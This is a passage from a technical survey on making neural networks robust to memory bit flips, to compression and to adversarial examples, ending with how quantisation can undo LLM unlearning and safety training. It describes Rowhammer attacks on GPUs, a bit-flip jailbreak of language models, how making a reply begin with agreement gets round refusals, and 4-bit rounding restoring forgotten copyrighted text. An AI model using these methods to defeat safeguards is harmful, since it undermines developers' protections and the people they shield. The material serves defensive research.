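Stutz and colleagues measured the harm from deliberately chosen bit flips by assuming an attacker who knows the whole network and can flip a limited number of bits, at most one per weight. They used the gradient of the loss to search for the most harmful combination of flips, much as attackers search for adversarial examples. They also trained networks to resist this attack by flipping bits chosen by this search, instead of random bits, at each training step.

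The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images misclassified under the most damaging attack found. Random guessing would misclassify 90%.

| Training | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust format only | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| With clipping | 20.5% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| With clipping and random errors | 14.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% |
| With clipping and chosen errors | 15.2% | 26.2% | 55.1% | 77.4% |

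Training a network to tolerate random errors also gives it some protection against chosen ones. The protection is greater than experience with adversarial examples would suggest, since training on random noise generally does little against those. But networks tolerate far fewer chosen errors than random ones. The network in the third row trained with about 880,000 wrong bits at a time, and 320 well-chosen ones were enough to make it fail on a third of the images. Training on chosen errors made a clear difference only at 320 flips. It helped much more on the simpler MNIST digits, where 160 flips left the best network wrong on 19.4% of images, compared with 69.9% after training on random errors.

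The results also depend heavily on the attack. With 320 flips chosen by an older search method, the clipped network misclassified only 25.0% of images, compared with 60.8% in the table. A better search method might therefore produce error rates even higher than those in the table.

The test is harsher than a real attack in one respect, though, because it lets the attacker flip any bit in the network, while a real attacker can flip only the bits stored in weak memory cells.

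### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits deliberately. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits change. An attacker can do this with an ordinary program on the same machine, without permission to write to the memory under attack.

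Researchers had known about Rowhammer on ordinary processors for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it on a separate graphics card, the type of hardware that runs most large models. The attack produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, on a card that the attacker and the victim took turns using. A single bit flip in the top exponent bit of a weight cut average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%, but a flip in the fraction hardly changed it. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, though eight attempts were usually enough.

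Each attempt flipped a bit in a different weight, more or less at random, and the damage came from the bit's position within the number rather than the weight's importance. An 8-bit integer format should therefore weaken this attack, because a flip can no longer make a weight thousands of times too large, though these experiments did not compare the two formats under the same attack. The integer format also requires the device to store a range for each row of units, and if it stores that range in floating point, one flip there could rescale the whole row. There are few such numbers, so protecting them should add little overhead.

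### Error-correcting memory and its limits

The standard hardware remedy for memory errors is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three or more may go undetected or cause it to change a correct bit by mistake.

On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that turning on ECC used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. Systems with these cards generally leave it off by default. In a service close to its latency limit, the slowdown could leave no time for another defence, such as an input filter. Lin and colleagues still considered the overhead reasonable, because ECC would have corrected every bit flip they produced.

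That conclusion held for about a year. Three further attacks on graphics memory caused more flips and used them to take control of the computer itself by corrupting the tables that determine which memory a program may access. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a far more intensive way of hammering that produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

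With so many flips, some fall in the same block. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one forced a reset. By the paper's estimate, an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service almost a quarter of the time. In the most serious demonstration, the attack took about four days to prepare and gained administrator rights on the host computer even with ECC on.

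The findings apply to one generation of cards with one type of memory. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with other types of memory. They report that NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defence against the earlier attacks. They told NVIDIA about the new attack in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The stronger remedies they discuss include codes that correct more errors and memory chips that count how often each row is read. They add that the overhead of many such defences on graphics cards is still unknown.

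### Protecting only the sensitive parts

A third approach protects only the parts where errors do the most harm. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, apply it to neural-network chips, where faults can strike the arithmetic circuits as well as the memory. Tripling every circuit and taking a majority vote would require too much extra hardware, so they triple only some of the circuits.

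They first rank the network's units by sensitivity. A small error Δx in a value x changes the output by approximately

$$f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)\approx f'(x)\,\Delta x,$$

so the units with the steepest slopes need the most protection. The chip sends those units to a separate, better-protected part of its hardware. For all units, it triplicates only the circuits that compute the highest bits, with more bits protected in the sensitive units.

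A model's quantisation settings affect how much of the chip needs protection. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers gives 16 bits, and adding up many products takes a 24-bit register. The chip keeps only 8 of those 24 bits for the next calculation, and the quantisation settings determine which 8. If a model may keep any 8 adjacent bits, the hardware has to protect almost every circuit that could produce an important bit. Ruling out the lowest positions shrinks the area that needs protection, which makes the hardware cheaper. Zhang and colleagues say this restriction need not reduce the model's accuracy.

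Because such choices affect one another, Zhang and colleagues set them together. They use Bayesian optimisation, a search method that draws on the results so far to decide which combination to try next. The problem they give it closely resembles the general design problem for cross-layer systems, with chip area as the quantity to minimise:

$$\min_v\;\text{area}(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_1(v)\ge 0.97A_0,\;\;A_2(v)\ge 0.95A_0,\;\;T(v)\le 1.1\,T_0,\;\;B(v)\le 1.1\,B_0.$$

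The vector v contains all the settings, including the share of units treated as sensitive, the number of protected bits and the size of the protected hardware. A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies when 0.01% and 0.02% of bits are wrong, and A₀ is the accuracy without faults. T is running time and B is memory bandwidth use, each compared with the unprotected design.

The search also skips combinations that cannot work. For example, if protecting two bits leaves the accuracy too low, protecting one bit will too. This reduces the number of trials, which is the main practical objection to joint design, but it requires designers to know in advance which settings always push accuracy in the same direction.

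Zhang and colleagues report that their design has advantages over versions that protect only one layer. They tested it with random faults in two image classifiers, so there is little evidence of how it handles faults chosen by an attacker. Their objective also leaves out energy use, although triplicated circuits consume energy.

### Where to pay for protection

Training requires the most work at the start and almost none afterwards. It suits frequent, scattered errors, whereas ECC suits rare ones. Stutz and colleagues calculate that when 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two errors, more than the usual code can repair. When 0.1% of bits are wrong, the share drops to about 0.2%. Ordinary ECC is therefore not enough for an operator who wants to save a lot of energy by lowering the voltage, but it may be enough to handle accidental faults in memory run at its normal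 voltage.

Combining low voltage with ECC also uses up the code's capacity to correct further errors. At a bit error rate of 1%, about a third of 64-bit words already contain exactly one error, and an attacker could make any of those words uncorrectable by flipping one more bit. Lowering the voltage would therefore save energy but weaken security, even if users noticed no loss of accuracy.

Selective protection adds chip area, and designers have to decide on much of it before manufacture. It works best when a few parts of the network matter much more than the rest. Weight clipping reduces this difference by spreading the computation across more of the network. A clipped network may need less protection overall, but it may also have fewer obvious places to put it. Zhang and colleagues do not include training among the settings in their search, so their results cannot show which effect is larger.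 Some parts of a clipped network still matter more than others. In one test by Stutz and colleagues, 320 bit flips confined to the first layer did more damage to a clipped network than 320 flips chosen by an attack that could target any layer.

The approaches differ most in what they protect. Error-tolerant training protects the weights and, with some tradeoffs, the inputs and intermediate results, but not the rest of the computer's memory. An attacker who uses Rowhammer to gain administrator rights can replace the model, however well it tolerates wrong bits. Only hardware protection, or keeping untrusted programs off the card, addresses that threat.

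### Large language models

The evidence for all these training methods comes from image classifiers. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, *PrisonBreak* (2025), that according to its title jailbreaks large language models (makes them ignore their safety training) with at most 25 chosen bit flips. Stutz and colleagues trained against loss of accuracy, but a model could keep its accuracy and still lose its safeguards.

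The methods also may not scale easily. On CIFAR-10, the version of clipping and random-error training tested against attackers raised the error rate without faults by about half a percentage point. On TinyImageNet, a harder task with more classes, the increase was 5.5 points, and 160 chosen bit flips still made the network misclassify 77% of images. Language models differ from both image classifiers, so these results are only weak evidence about them.

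Clipping and error training also have to be done while the model is being trained. A company that downloads a finished language model would have to train it further to add them. Otherwise, it can rely only on the number format and the hardware to limit the effects of memory errors.

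## Compressing an image classifier without losing its robustness

Unlike memory errors, compression changes a network's weights on purpose, removing some and rounding the rest. Engineers usually judge the result by its ordinary accuracy, but this check can miss a large loss of robust accuracy, because adversarial training works best in large networks and compression makes them smaller.

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much the missing connections matter by training a small image classifier from scratch without 75% of them. With ordinary training, it reached 92% of the complete network's accuracy, but with adversarial training it reached only 74% of the complete network's robust accuracy.

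### The training objective under a size limit

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_w\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\big).$$

In the inner problem, the attacker searches for the change δ that raises the loss ℓ the most without moving any pixel value by more than r. The outer problem is to find weights w that keep this worst-case loss low. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually set r to 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

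Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training procedure approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than r. After seven to ten steps, the training procedure updates the weights using the altered image. The network probably needs so much capacity because it has to classify every image within r of each example correctly, not only the example itself.

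A size limit adds two conditions to the same objective:

$$\|w\|_0\le k,\qquad w\in Q_b.$$

The first constraint allows at most k nonzero weights. The second allows those weights at most 2ᵇ different values, so each can be stored in b bits. This is a case of the general design problem in which the harm is the loss under attack and the only limit is memory.

Compressing a network after training moves its weights to a nearby point that satisfies the compression constraints, but that point is not guaranteed to be robust. Engineers therefore usually retrain the compressed network for a while, which recovers part of the lost robustness.

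### How rounding can help an attacker

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that quantising a network by rounding its internal values often amplifies small disturbances, even though a filter that reduces the number of brightness levels in an image removes them. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones.

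| Bits per value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, with the repair described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |

Going down to 5 bits cost a tenth of a point in ordinary accuracy and nine points under attack.

Rounding to whole numbers shows how this can happen. The values 2.40 and 2.45 both become 2, which removes the difference between them, but 2.4 and 2.6 become 2 and 3, which increases the difference from 0.2 to 1. Lin and colleagues compared the first layer's outputs for clean and attacked images. Rounding to 3 bits brought the outputs closer together when r was small, but pushed them further apart when r was above 3.

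A disturbance that starts small does not stay small, either. If each row of units can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.2, then 28 rows can stretch it about 165 times. The repair is to add a penalty during training,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l\big\|W_l^{\top}W_l-I\big\|^2,$$

which pushes each weight matrix W towards one that preserves lengths. Disturbances then stay small enough for rounding to remove them. In the table's last column, the 5-bit network does better under attack than the full-precision one, with an ordinary accuracy of 95.8%. A multi-step attack would probably lower all of these figures.

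*Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the reverse pattern for networks without the penalty. Under FGSM, a 1-bit network scored 75.1% and a full-precision one 70.0%. However, the attack was much milder. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, its limit was less than a quarter of the one Lin and colleagues used, so the disturbance may have been small enough for rounding to remove. Whether quantisation helps or harms robustness therefore depends partly on which attack the evaluator picks.

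### Compressing during adversarial training

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, tackle the constrained problem directly. Their method, ATMC, combines pruning and quantisation with factorisation, which writes a large matrix as a product of simpler ones. It stores each weight matrix as

$$W=UV+C.$$

The product UV can represent patterns that many weights share, while C holds the exceptions. Together the three matrices have more entries than W, so all the saving comes from setting most of those entries to zero. The limit k applies to the whole network, so the optimisation can keep more weights in some parts of the network than in others.

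Satisfying either condition alone is easy, but satisfying both at once is hard. ATMC therefore keeps two copies of the weights, a sparse copy w and a quantised copy w′, and repeats four steps:

1. Use PGD to find harmful changes to a batch of images.
2. Adjust w to reduce the loss on those images and to bring it closer to w′, then set everything but the k largest entries to zero.
3. Sort the weights into 2ᵇ groups of similar values, plus one group fixed at zero, and build w′ by replacing each weight with its group's average.
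4. Add the remaining difference between w and w′ to a running total, which pulls the copies together more strongly in the next round.

The running total acts like the multipliers in the wireless-network problems, penalizing disagreement between the copies. Because this problem isn't convex, the penalty does not guarantee the best solution.

Gui and colleagues compared ATMC with simpler methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 21 million weights. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with r = 8.

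| Method | 0.5% of weights kept | 0.3% kept | 0.1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then pruning and retraining | 45.7% | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| Pruning during adversarial training | 48.1% | 45.6% | 35.3% |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 48.8% | 46.5% | 36.1% |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 48.1% | 44.9% | 35.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from pruning during adversarial training, and ATMC's structure adds less than a percentage point. The structure helps more at extreme compression. In a larger network with r = 4 and 0.08% of the weights kept, pruning after adversarial training gave 32.5%, pruning during it gave 40.2%, and ATMC gave 43.5%.

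Learning the quantisation during training helps in a similar way. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, rounding an ATMC network to 8 bits after training instead lowered robust accuracy by 1 point with 1% of the weights kept and by 5 points with 0.1% kept.

The reported sizes somewhat understate the storage needed, because Gui and colleagues count the bits in the remaining weights but not the bits needed to record where those weights are. If 0.5% of the entries remain in random positions, each position takes about 9 bits, more than an 8-bit weight. The 8-bit version would then be about 2.4 times smaller than the 32-bit one, rather than four times. Gui and colleagues do not report energy use, although they note that a designer could replace the size limit with a limit on energy.

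### Learning which weights to remove

The standard way to prune a network is to remove its smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. HYDRA drops this assumption and uses the adversarial loss itself to choose which weights to remove. For a network that has already gone through adversarial training, it looks for a mask m of zeros and ones:

$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\,w\odot m),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|m\|_0\le k.$$

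The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its own entry in the mask. Gradient methods cannot adjust a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so each weight gets an importance score that can take any value. The network runs with only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, but the procedure updates all the scores, so a weight that has dropped out can return. Once the mask settles, the remaining weights go through more adversarial training.

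The starting scores are critical. HYDRA sets them in proportion to the weights, so the search begins from ordinary pruning and improves on it. When 99% of the weights were removed, starting from random scores instead lowered robust accuracy by about 5 points.

Sehwag and colleagues tested a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10 with r = 8, using 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. Before pruning, its robust accuracy was 51.9%.

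| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |

The second method also used adversarial training before and after pruning, so its gap to HYDRA comes from the choice of which weights to remove. With 99% of the weights removed, HYDRA's ordinary accuracy was also 10 points higher, and the whole procedure took only about 10% more computation. A small network trained from scratch did far worse, so starting with a large network is evidently useful even when most of it will be removed.

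Choosing which weights to keep can even provide some of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0% and searched for the best half of its connections, without changing any weight's value. The half they found had a robust accuracy of 43.5%.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing 95% of the weights cut robust accuracy from 32.0% to 21.4% with HYDRA and to 19.6% with ordinary pruning. In this test, the choice of pruning method mattered much less than the decision to remove so many weights.

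The other concerns energy. HYDRA leaves zeros scattered through the network, and many processors still multiply by them. Removing whole filters (groups of weights that work as a unit) makes the computation smaller on almost any processor. But removing half the filters from VGG-16 cut its robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0%, or to 34.7% when the smallest filters were removed first. Removing 90% of the individual connections caused a much smaller loss. The compression ratios in the table are therefore a poor guide to battery life, and Sehwag and colleagues give no energy measurements.

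### Changing the precision at random

A third design uses quantisation as a defence. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that an adversarial example made for an adversarially trained model at one precision often fails when the same model runs at another. The server can therefore pick a precision at random for each input, and the attacker won't know which one to prepare for.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into both training and hardware. Each training step picks a precision between 4 and 16 bits, quantises the network to it, finds adversarial examples for that version and updates the weights. The network keeps separate normalisation statistics for each precision, which makes the versions less alike and attacks harder to transfer between them.

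Their baseline was the same classifier with ordinary adversarial training at full precision. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with r = 8.

| Attack | Full precision | Random precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| PGD on the average of all precisions | 51.2% | 60.1% |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 54.6% |

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, some of which need no gradients. Robust accuracy also improved over full precision on ImageNet, rising from 32.8% to 42.9% under 10-step PGD with r = 4.

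The scheme needs unusual hardware. Bit Fusion, a chip design that builds its multiplications from 2-bit pieces, supports only a few precisions, so it runs a 5-bit model at the speed of an 8-bit one. Another design, Stripes, processes numbers bit by bit, which lets it handle any precision, but it is slower at low ones. Fu and colleagues combine the two approaches by grouping small bit-by-bit units, with four units sharing each 8-bit multiplication. In simulations at equal precision, their chip was 1.9 to 7.6 times as energy-efficient as Bit Fusion and 1.3 to 2.9 times as energy-efficient as Stripes.

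Those ratios measure the chip rather than the defence. If every precision from 4 to 16 bits is equally likely, the average is 10 bits, so a device that always ran at 4 or 8 bits would normally use less energy on the same chip. The running time also varies between inputs, as it does in networks with early exits, so a strict latency limit has to allow for the 16-bit case. Fu and colleagues suggest switching to a lower range, such as 4 to 8 bits, when the battery is low or the surroundings are safe, although this reduces robustness somewhat.

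Random precision is still an example of cross-layer design, because the training method and the chip would be of little use without each other. The training method makes the model work at every precision, and the chip makes switching between precisions practical.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

The staircase filter in the edge framework could make an attack fail by leaving it little gradient (slope of the loss) to follow, even where harmful changes exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Rounding inside a network can cause it in the same way, and randomness can cause it by giving the attacker a different gradient each time.

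An attacker can get around rounding by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there, as Lin and colleagues did in their own tests. HYDRA's pruned networks have normal gradients until they are rounded to 8 bits. Sehwag and colleagues tested the 8-bit versions with examples made for the 32-bit network and with an attack that needs no gradients, and found a loss of less than half a point. They describe both tests as substitutes for PGD, so this result is weaker evidence than the results for pruning alone.

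For randomness, the remedy is to average. An attacker who knows the possible precisions q₁ to qₙ can follow

$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_{q_i}(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

which points towards a change that fools many versions at once. Randomness can survive this attack to some extent. Let c_q be 1 if the q-bit version classifies the altered image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\min_\delta\frac1n\sum_q c_q(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_q\min_\delta c_q(x+\delta).$$

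The attacker has to choose one change for all versions on the left, but may choose a separate change for each version on the right. A random defence is therefore at least as strong as its versions are on average, and it is stronger than that average only if no single change fools them all.

In tests by Fu and colleagues, random precision raised robust accuracy against PGD by 14 points, but an averaging attack removed 5 of them. Against AutoAttack, which picked a precision at random and did not average, the gain was 7 points and robust accuracy was 54.6%, the lowest in the table. The true figure may be lower, because an attacker could combine AutoAttack's methods with averaging, and Fu and colleagues report no test of that combination.

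Fu and colleagues also argue that their defence shows none of the usual signs of masking, but that is weak evidence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a different random defence, which adds noise inside the network. That defence improved robust accuracy against FGSM and 10-step PGD on both a conventional image classifier and a vision transformer (an image model with the architecture used for language models). But it made both networks less robust to attacks that averaged over the noise than they were without it.

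Results on other random or mixed-precision defences also suggest caution. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that one adaptive step, by an attacker who assumed a particular kind of noise, lowered the accuracy of the defended models by at least 44.3%. With unlimited steps, accuracy fell to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined EMPIR, in which one full-precision network and two low-precision networks vote on the answer. The original evaluation included no explicit adaptive attack, and masking was a natural suspicion because of the low-precision networks.

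Of the three compression designs, HYDRA has the strongest evidence. Under AutoAttack, the original VGG-16 network scored 48.3% and the version with 95% of its weights removed scored 44.8%. This drop of 3.5 points is close to the 3.2 points measured with PGD, so pruning does not seem to have hidden the gradient. Sehwag and colleagues also pruned networks trained for verified robustness, where a mathematical proof shows that no change within r can alter the answer, so hiding the gradient cannot inflate the score. With r = 2, one such network had a verified accuracy of 45.5% before pruning and 39.4% after HYDRA removed 99% of its weights, compared with 34.6% after ordinary pruning.

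Gui and colleagues tested ATMC with PGD, FGSM and one other gradient-based attack at several strengths. ATMC adds no randomness, and PGD is a reasonable test of its 32-bit version. Its 8-bit networks also have normal gradients with respect to the image, since ATMC rounds only the stored weights and not the values computed from them. A test with AutoAttack would still be useful.

### Inexact arithmetic as a defence

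*Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to circuits, replacing a chip's exact multiplier with one that uses less power but makes mistakes. The design simplifies the multiplication of the floating-point numbers' fractions, which takes 81% of a multiplier's power. It leaves the exponents exact because errors in them could ruin the network's accuracy.

A multiplier adds up many partial results, using small circuits that each add three bits, A, B and a carry. The simplified circuit ignores the carry and outputs B as the sum and A as the new carry. When A is 1 and the other two bits are 0, it outputs a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which represents 2 instead of 1. It gives the wrong result for four of the eight possible inputs. The errors depend on the data, and in 96% of random multiplications the result was too large in magnitude. According to Guesmi and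 colleagues, this tends to strengthen the features that the network already responds to, and accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes.

They report that the inexact hardware reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 87% on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and 71.5% on AlexNet, while using up to 50% less energy. Like output clipping in the edge framework, the method needs no retraining.

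The inexact version is only a modest obstacle to an attacker who knows about the hardware. The main robustness figures come from adversarial examples made for another model, either the exact version or an imitation. Attackers with full access to the inexact version still succeeded, but the image quality of their examples was 4 decibels lower on average, which corresponds to changes about 1.6 times as large.

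The energy saving also depends on which multiplier the design is compared with. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022), a survey, credits the design with 50% less power and 67% less chip area. *Defending with Errors* (2022), a follow-up, gives reductions of 50% to 88% in power and 67% to 81% in delay. But Guesmi and colleagues replaced a multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers. A battery-powered device would probably already use 8-bit integers, which have no separate fraction to multiply inexactly. A designer may therefore have to choose between the saving from inexact multiplication and the saving from 8-bit integers.

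### Where robust compression stands

The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same general pattern as the experiments above. Compressing a model without accounting for robustness may reduce it, while methods that include the adversarial loss can keep much of it. The review covers pruning before, after and in alternation with adversarial training, and pruning did no harm in some settings.

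More recent disputes are often about the quality of the attacks. In 2024, researchers published an adaptive attack on a defence that combines several resolutions of the same image inside one model. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* then found a mistake in the attack's code, which had let pixel values change by up to 160 when the limit was 8. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness. A report that a defence failed therefore needs checking as carefully as a report that it worked, most simply by measuring how far the altered images are from the originals.

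Newer proposals for quantised networks also address adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image by a large amount, such as a sticker on a road sign. A limit of 8 on the change to each pixel does not cover this attack, and random precision appears to offer little protection against it.

There is less evidence for vision transformers. ATMC, HYDRA and random precision were all developed on convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, and their compression ratios may not hold for transformers. An engineer would have to repeat the comparison against pruning after training, and measure energy use on the actual device, before relying on any of these methods to compress a robust transformer.

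## Quantising a language model after safety training

Compression can make an image classifier less robust in general. In a language model, it can undo specific changes, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or to forget a book. Developers usually make these changes last, by adjusting a model that already works. Quantisation then rounds the weights to save memory and time, and the rounding can remove the adjustment.

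Rounding a model with 7 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from about 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) write in *Decoding Compressed Trust* that rounding a 13-billion-weight model to 4 bits takes half an hour on one graphics card, and that the rounded model runs about three times as fast. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party who ran a single command and checked only that the copy was still capable.

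### Unlearning, safety training and rounding

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if certain texts had never been in its training data, without the expense of training it again. A publisher might demand it for a copyrighted book, or a person for their contact details. The usual approach minimises two losses together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(\theta)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(\theta)\big].$$

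Here θ stands for the model's weights. The loss ℓ_f is high while the model still retains the unwanted text, ℓ_r is high if the model gets worse at material it should keep, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

Developers can make the model forget a text with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the text becomes less likely. They can also use negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text as an example of a bad answer. To preserve the model's other knowledge, they either continue ordinary training on the retained material or penalise changes in the model's predictions about it.

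Like quantisation, safety fine-tuning adjusts a finished model. It uses examples of good and bad answers to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Whether the model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. If an attacker can make the reply begin with agreement, the model will often go on to answer the request.

Post-training quantisation comes after safety training. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Two popular refinements, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. GPTQ uses this data to adjust the weights and compensate for rounding errors, while AWQ uses it to find the most important weights and preserve them better. Neither method gives special treatment to the changes made during safety training.

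### How rounding can erase a small change

For a group of weights whose largest absolute value is M, rounding to N bits gives

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{M}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If M is 0.8, the step Δ at 4 bits is 0.1. If unlearning then moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding stores both values as 0.5 and erases the change. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values round to about 0.519 and 0.538 and remain distinct.

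*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that quantisation is most likely to undo unlearning when the method changes the weights as little as possible to keep the model useful. Three common benchmarks use learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment) of 10⁻⁵ or less, whereas the developers of Llama 3 8B trained it at up to 3 × 10⁻⁴. After rounding, the unlearned model may be almost identical to the original.

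This argument overlooks that rounding enlarges a change that crosses a boundary, as it does with disturbances inside an image classifier. For example, a weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 goes from a stored value of 0.5 to 0.6. If the weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a move of 0.02 changes the stored value of one weight in five by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore turns a small change to every weight into a large change to a few of them. Experiments show that this rougher version of the change often fails to suppress the text, but the argument does not explain why.

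### What came back at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone and with each of the two ways of protecting the retained material. They used LLaMA-2 7B with BBC news articles and ICLM-7B with the Harry Potter novels. To measure recall, they gave the model the opening of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match. The scores for the novels follow.

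| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits was almost harmless, but rounding to 4 bits restored most of the text. The model trained using gradient ascent with continued training looks like an exception only on this measure. On questions about the novels, its score rose from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the rounded original model's 36.8.

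Methods that protect retained material left the models with an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The percentages after rounding seem to use the original model, also rounded, as the baseline. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 89% for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, which matches 75.6 divided by 85.3.

Gradient ascent without any protection kept recall at zero even at 4 bits, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the material it should have retained. NPO alone ruined the news model in the same way at full precision. Rounding that model to 4 bits partly restored it, raising recall of the forgotten articles to 16.2 and the score on retained material to 27.9. Rounding therefore seems to move a model back towards the original.

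Using GPTQ or AWQ made little difference, perhaps because their calibration data is general text unrelated to what the model should forget. RMU, which is meant to produce deeper forgetting by altering the model's internal representations, also failed, with recall of the novels rising from 14.2 to 50.5. The reversal was smaller on a benchmark about famous people. Gradient ascent cut the original model's score on questions about them from 76.4 to 27.6, and rounding raised it to 49.3.

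A small learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The original model learned the novels in five passes at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and Zhang and colleagues used the same rate and number of passes to remove them. Yet 4-bit rounding preserved most of what the model had learned and undid most of the unlearning. The penalty for disturbing retained material may account for some of this difference, since it holds the weights close to their starting values during unlearning.

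### A larger update and its cost

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, called SURE, raises the learning rate about tenfold but restricts the changes to a few parts of the model. It scores each module i (an attention head, for example) by the size of the forgetting loss's gradient with respect to that module's weights:

$$s_i=\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_f(\theta)\big\|.$$

Only the top 1% to 10% of modules change. The next table compares the models after rounding to 4 bits. Retained knowledge is the model's score on questions about related material it should still know.

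| Unlearning method | Recall | Recall with SURE | Retained knowledge | Retained knowledge with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 17.9 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 75.6 | 16.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO, continued training | 66.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 70.9 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE reduced recall to about the level of a model that had never seen the novels, but it also lowered retained knowledge by between 6 and 16 points. Other abilities sometimes declined far more. With gradient ascent and continued training, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also found that SURE was highly sensitive to its settings.

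A model can retain knowledge of a text that it can no longer recite. With NPO and the prediction penalty, the quantised SURE model could no longer recite the novels, but it scored 36.9 on questions about them, the same as the quantised original.

### Whether rounding also weakens refusals

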